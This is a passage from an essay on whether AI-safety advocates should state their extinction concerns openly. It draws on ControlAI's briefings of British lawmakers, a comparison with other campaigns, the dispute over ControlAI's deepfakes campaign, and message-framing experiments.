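Sunstein's first kind of agreement, on an abstraction, resembles a conflationary alliance. But legislators who write "reasonable" into a statute usually know they have left the details for later, while members of such an alliance may think they have already settled the details.

A conflationary alliance does need silence, because its members can't explain what they mean without finding out that they want different things. But that silence protects an appearance of agreement, so the advocate can't justify it by saying that allies need to agree only on the policy.

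### Telling lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, began contacting British lawmakers in December 2024 to tell them that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, is the "Gabe" who wrote with Connor Leahy that hiding one's beliefs is a form of lying. By its own count, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers by February 2026, and 112 had publicly supported its campaign.

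Alfour says experts warned him that politicians couldn't hear about extinction and advised him to talk about current problems instead. He thinks they misjudged the obstacle. In his experience, most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence, so the hard parts are getting their attention, informing them, and finding something useful for each to do. He writes that persuading them is "literally the easiest step," because people already want to stay alive.

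Supporters sign a four-sentence statement. The first sentence notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The second says that specialized AI brings growth and better public services. The third says that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and the fourth calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

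A member of Parliament could sign this without expecting AI to kill anyone. The first sentence only reports what others have said, and the next two appeal to growth and security, so the signatures don't show how many lawmakers came to fear extinction. But they are relevant to whether agreement needs silence, because ControlAI stated its operative reason at the start and still got signatures, perhaps including some from people who don't share it.

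One skeptic counted 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112; the rest sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. A search for five of those 35 found one speech on superintelligence. For the other four, it found either nothing or remarks on topics such as deepfakes and data centers. In the same month, 33 members signed a motion about chatbots and children. Another commenter suggested that a vague statement needs only attention, whereas a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money needs lawmakers who really accept the argument for it. This objection is stronger, because a candid briefing might persuade a lawmaker to sign a statement but not to vote for such a law.

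The most detailed assessment comes from two members of Torchbearer Community, one of whom signs as lgonza. It is less independent than it may look, because some ControlAI staff founded the community, and ControlAI commented on the draft and provided some of the data. The writers disclose all of this. They report that 125 lawmakers had signed by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who had not already supported the cause, 48.5% of those who took a meeting later signed.

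They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The table uses their figures for four of the nine campaigns. The last two columns were calculated by division.

| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | about 3 | 94 | 31 |
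| Zero Hour, on climate and nature | 246 lawmakers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, on an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, on a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI does well here for its size, though not clearly better than Zero Hour. It looks slower if we count only its supporters in the Commons, who numbered about 46, or 35 a year, the same as Zero Hour's rate and well below the other two. In its favor, ControlAI started with no contacts and a subject most politicians had never heard of, whereas 61% of the public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began. The Big Ask, on the other hand, asked most of its supporters only to sign a parliamentary motion, and it ended with an Act of Parliament.

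None of these figures can show what candor contributed. Polite, persistent briefings might work for almost any new cause that no party opposes yet. ControlAI had no second team giving similar lawmakers a different reason to sign the same statement, and such a team might have collected 60 signatures or 200. The conversion rate also leaves out everyone who turned down a meeting, and some of them may have declined because the invitation mentioned extinction.

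The campaign has also reached few of the people who write government bills. Torchbearer found about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister, compared with 530 for the AI industry and its supporters. The campaign's best result beyond signatures is perhaps an amendment eleven MPs proposed in March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report that considers superintelligence as a possible cause. The House had not considered the amendment by early May.

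### The deepfakes campaign

In its early days, before it led with the risk of extinction, ControlAI ran short campaigns to get its funding going, including one against deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. The campaign page warned that anyone could make a deepfake of someone from one photograph or ten seconds of speech, and that people used them for sexual abuse, fraud and harassment.

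Oliver Habryka, a critic from within the AI safety community, later called the campaign misleading. He thought it had exaggerated the problem with carefully selected statistics. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and that its real aim was to slow AI down. He thought heavy regulation of AI because of deepfakes alone would do more harm than good.

Alfour denied that ControlAI had misled anyone. He said the campaign's arguments were in its report and that most people find nonconsensual pornography abhorrent whether or not they have heard of extinction risk. He also asked Habryka which words on the page had overstated the danger, and by how much.

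They were arguing about two questions. Outsiders can check the first, whether the statistics were selective. The second, whether ControlAI thought deepfakes were reason enough for the laws it wanted, is harder to establish. If it did, it offered a reason it considered sufficient, although it cared more about another. If it didn't, it was like the advocate who puts security at 4 and the cost at 10. Habryka's own cost-benefit judgment doesn't settle the second question, because Alfour may have judged differently.

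Alfour himself now counts the campaign among ControlAI's detours from talking plainly about extinction. Once people knew what ControlAI feared most, some of them doubted that its earlier work had been sincere. An advocate who expects to disclose her reason some day could meet the same doubt.

### What framing experiments measure

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how people react to different arguments about AI. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

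The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one. After a few minutes' reading, the average rose slightly on a five-point scale, by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and the third study found no such effect. In all groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

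This is mildly good news for a candid advocate, because mentioning extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about other harms. But Hoes and Gilardi's article covers only what people believed about AI's dangers. They also asked about petitions and policies but don't give those results in the article.

In other tests, extinction was a weak way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Social Change Lab, a British research organization, reported a similar ranking in March 2026 from a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction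 14. These scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI improving itself ever faster feels unrealistic. And they respond more readily to things they can connect with their own lives, which is easier with a child's chatbot than with a machine takeover. As evidence, they point out that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists signed public warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news reports of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

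They recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This is the same tactic as the memo's and Baum's advice to emphasize near-term AI, but on the scale of a mass campaign. Like Baum, they published their advice openly, but the parents who later see the advertisements probably won't have read the paper.

All of these experiments compare one topic with another, but the advocate is deciding whether to add one sentence about extinction to her military argument. To measure the effect of that sentence, a researcher would need to send some people the memo as it stands and others the memo with the sentence, and ask both groups about the same bill. Suppose support was 60% after the plain memo, 57% after the memo with the sentence, and 40% after a memo about nothing but extinction. Candor would have lowered support by 3 points, but an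 advocate who compared only the plain memo with the extinction memo would think it had lowered support by 20.

To detect a difference of 3 points by the usual standards, the experiment would need about 4,200 people in each group, four times as many as Trippenbach and colleagues had in total. Even a trial that included all 535 members of Congress could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more. Advocates are therefore unlikely to get a precise answer for the people they most want to persuade, and will have to rely partly on judgment.

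### Poor openings and unreliable allies

Extinction may still be the wrong subject to begin with. If a legislator has ten minutes and extinction makes him think of films about killer robots, he could stop listening before the advocate reaches the bill. That is a sensible reason to start with something else, but not to leave extinction out, since she can mention it on the second page or at the end of the meeting. ControlAI's results suggest that many lawmakers will listen even when extinction comes first, at least in a private conversation. Unlike an advertisement, a briefing leaves time for questions, which may partly explain why ControlAI's experience differs from the message tests.

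Anton Leicht's objections concern what happens after the allies join. Besides his warning about legislators whose interest in AI safety is only incidental, he has advised safety advocates against building a popular movement, partly because they could lose control of its demands. Someone who opposes a data center because it will raise local electricity bills is satisfied if the company builds it in the next state. The advocate has then helped organize people who want something she doesn't care about and may oppose what she asks for next.

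This is a strong argument against choosing allies merely because they are numerous, but it doesn't favor silence. If the advocate recruits people by talking about electricity bills and never mentions her own concern, she can't know which of them would support her on anything else. Stating her concern would at least let her find out earlier, though it wouldn't make an opportunist loyal. A politician can sign a statement that mentions extinction to annoy an unpopular industry, then drop the subject after the election.

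Leicht's worry is a reason not to read too much into the two coalitions. When Bannon and Rice sign the same page, it shows that people with very different views can agree in public, but not that they would still agree if Congress were voting on a particular threshold and penalty. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas hoped that a united front would influence policymakers, but a policymaker may reasonably ask how much of it would remain when such a vote came.

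### Why an explanation might end the agreement

Agreement doesn't always need silence. The signatories of the October statement could read one another's reasons, and ControlAI told lawmakers what it feared before it asked for their support. Advocates probably do win some votes by keeping quiet about a reason, but nobody has measured how many. The experiments that find extinction an unpopular reason don't test what happens when an advocate mentions it alongside another one.

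Suppose the advocate adds her sentence and the legislator withdraws. He may still think the chip bill is right on military grounds but be afraid of looking ridiculous. In that case, her silence would have kept bad press from ending an agreement on the merits. This is the best case for silence, and the fear is realistic, since Nvidia has already mocked supporters of chip controls as doomers. But it is becoming less common as more politicians talk about loss of control themselves.

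But he may withdraw because he had taken her support as an expert's opinion that the military benefit was large, and now learns that she thinks it is small. Or he may realize that by "keeping ahead of China" she meant gaining time to slow down, while he meant building faster. In both cases, she needed to stay silent only because he misunderstood her judgment or the policy. So an advocate who is sure that one honest sentence would lose the vote should ask herself why. If the sentence would lose the vote by correcting a misunderstanding like these, that is a reason to include it.
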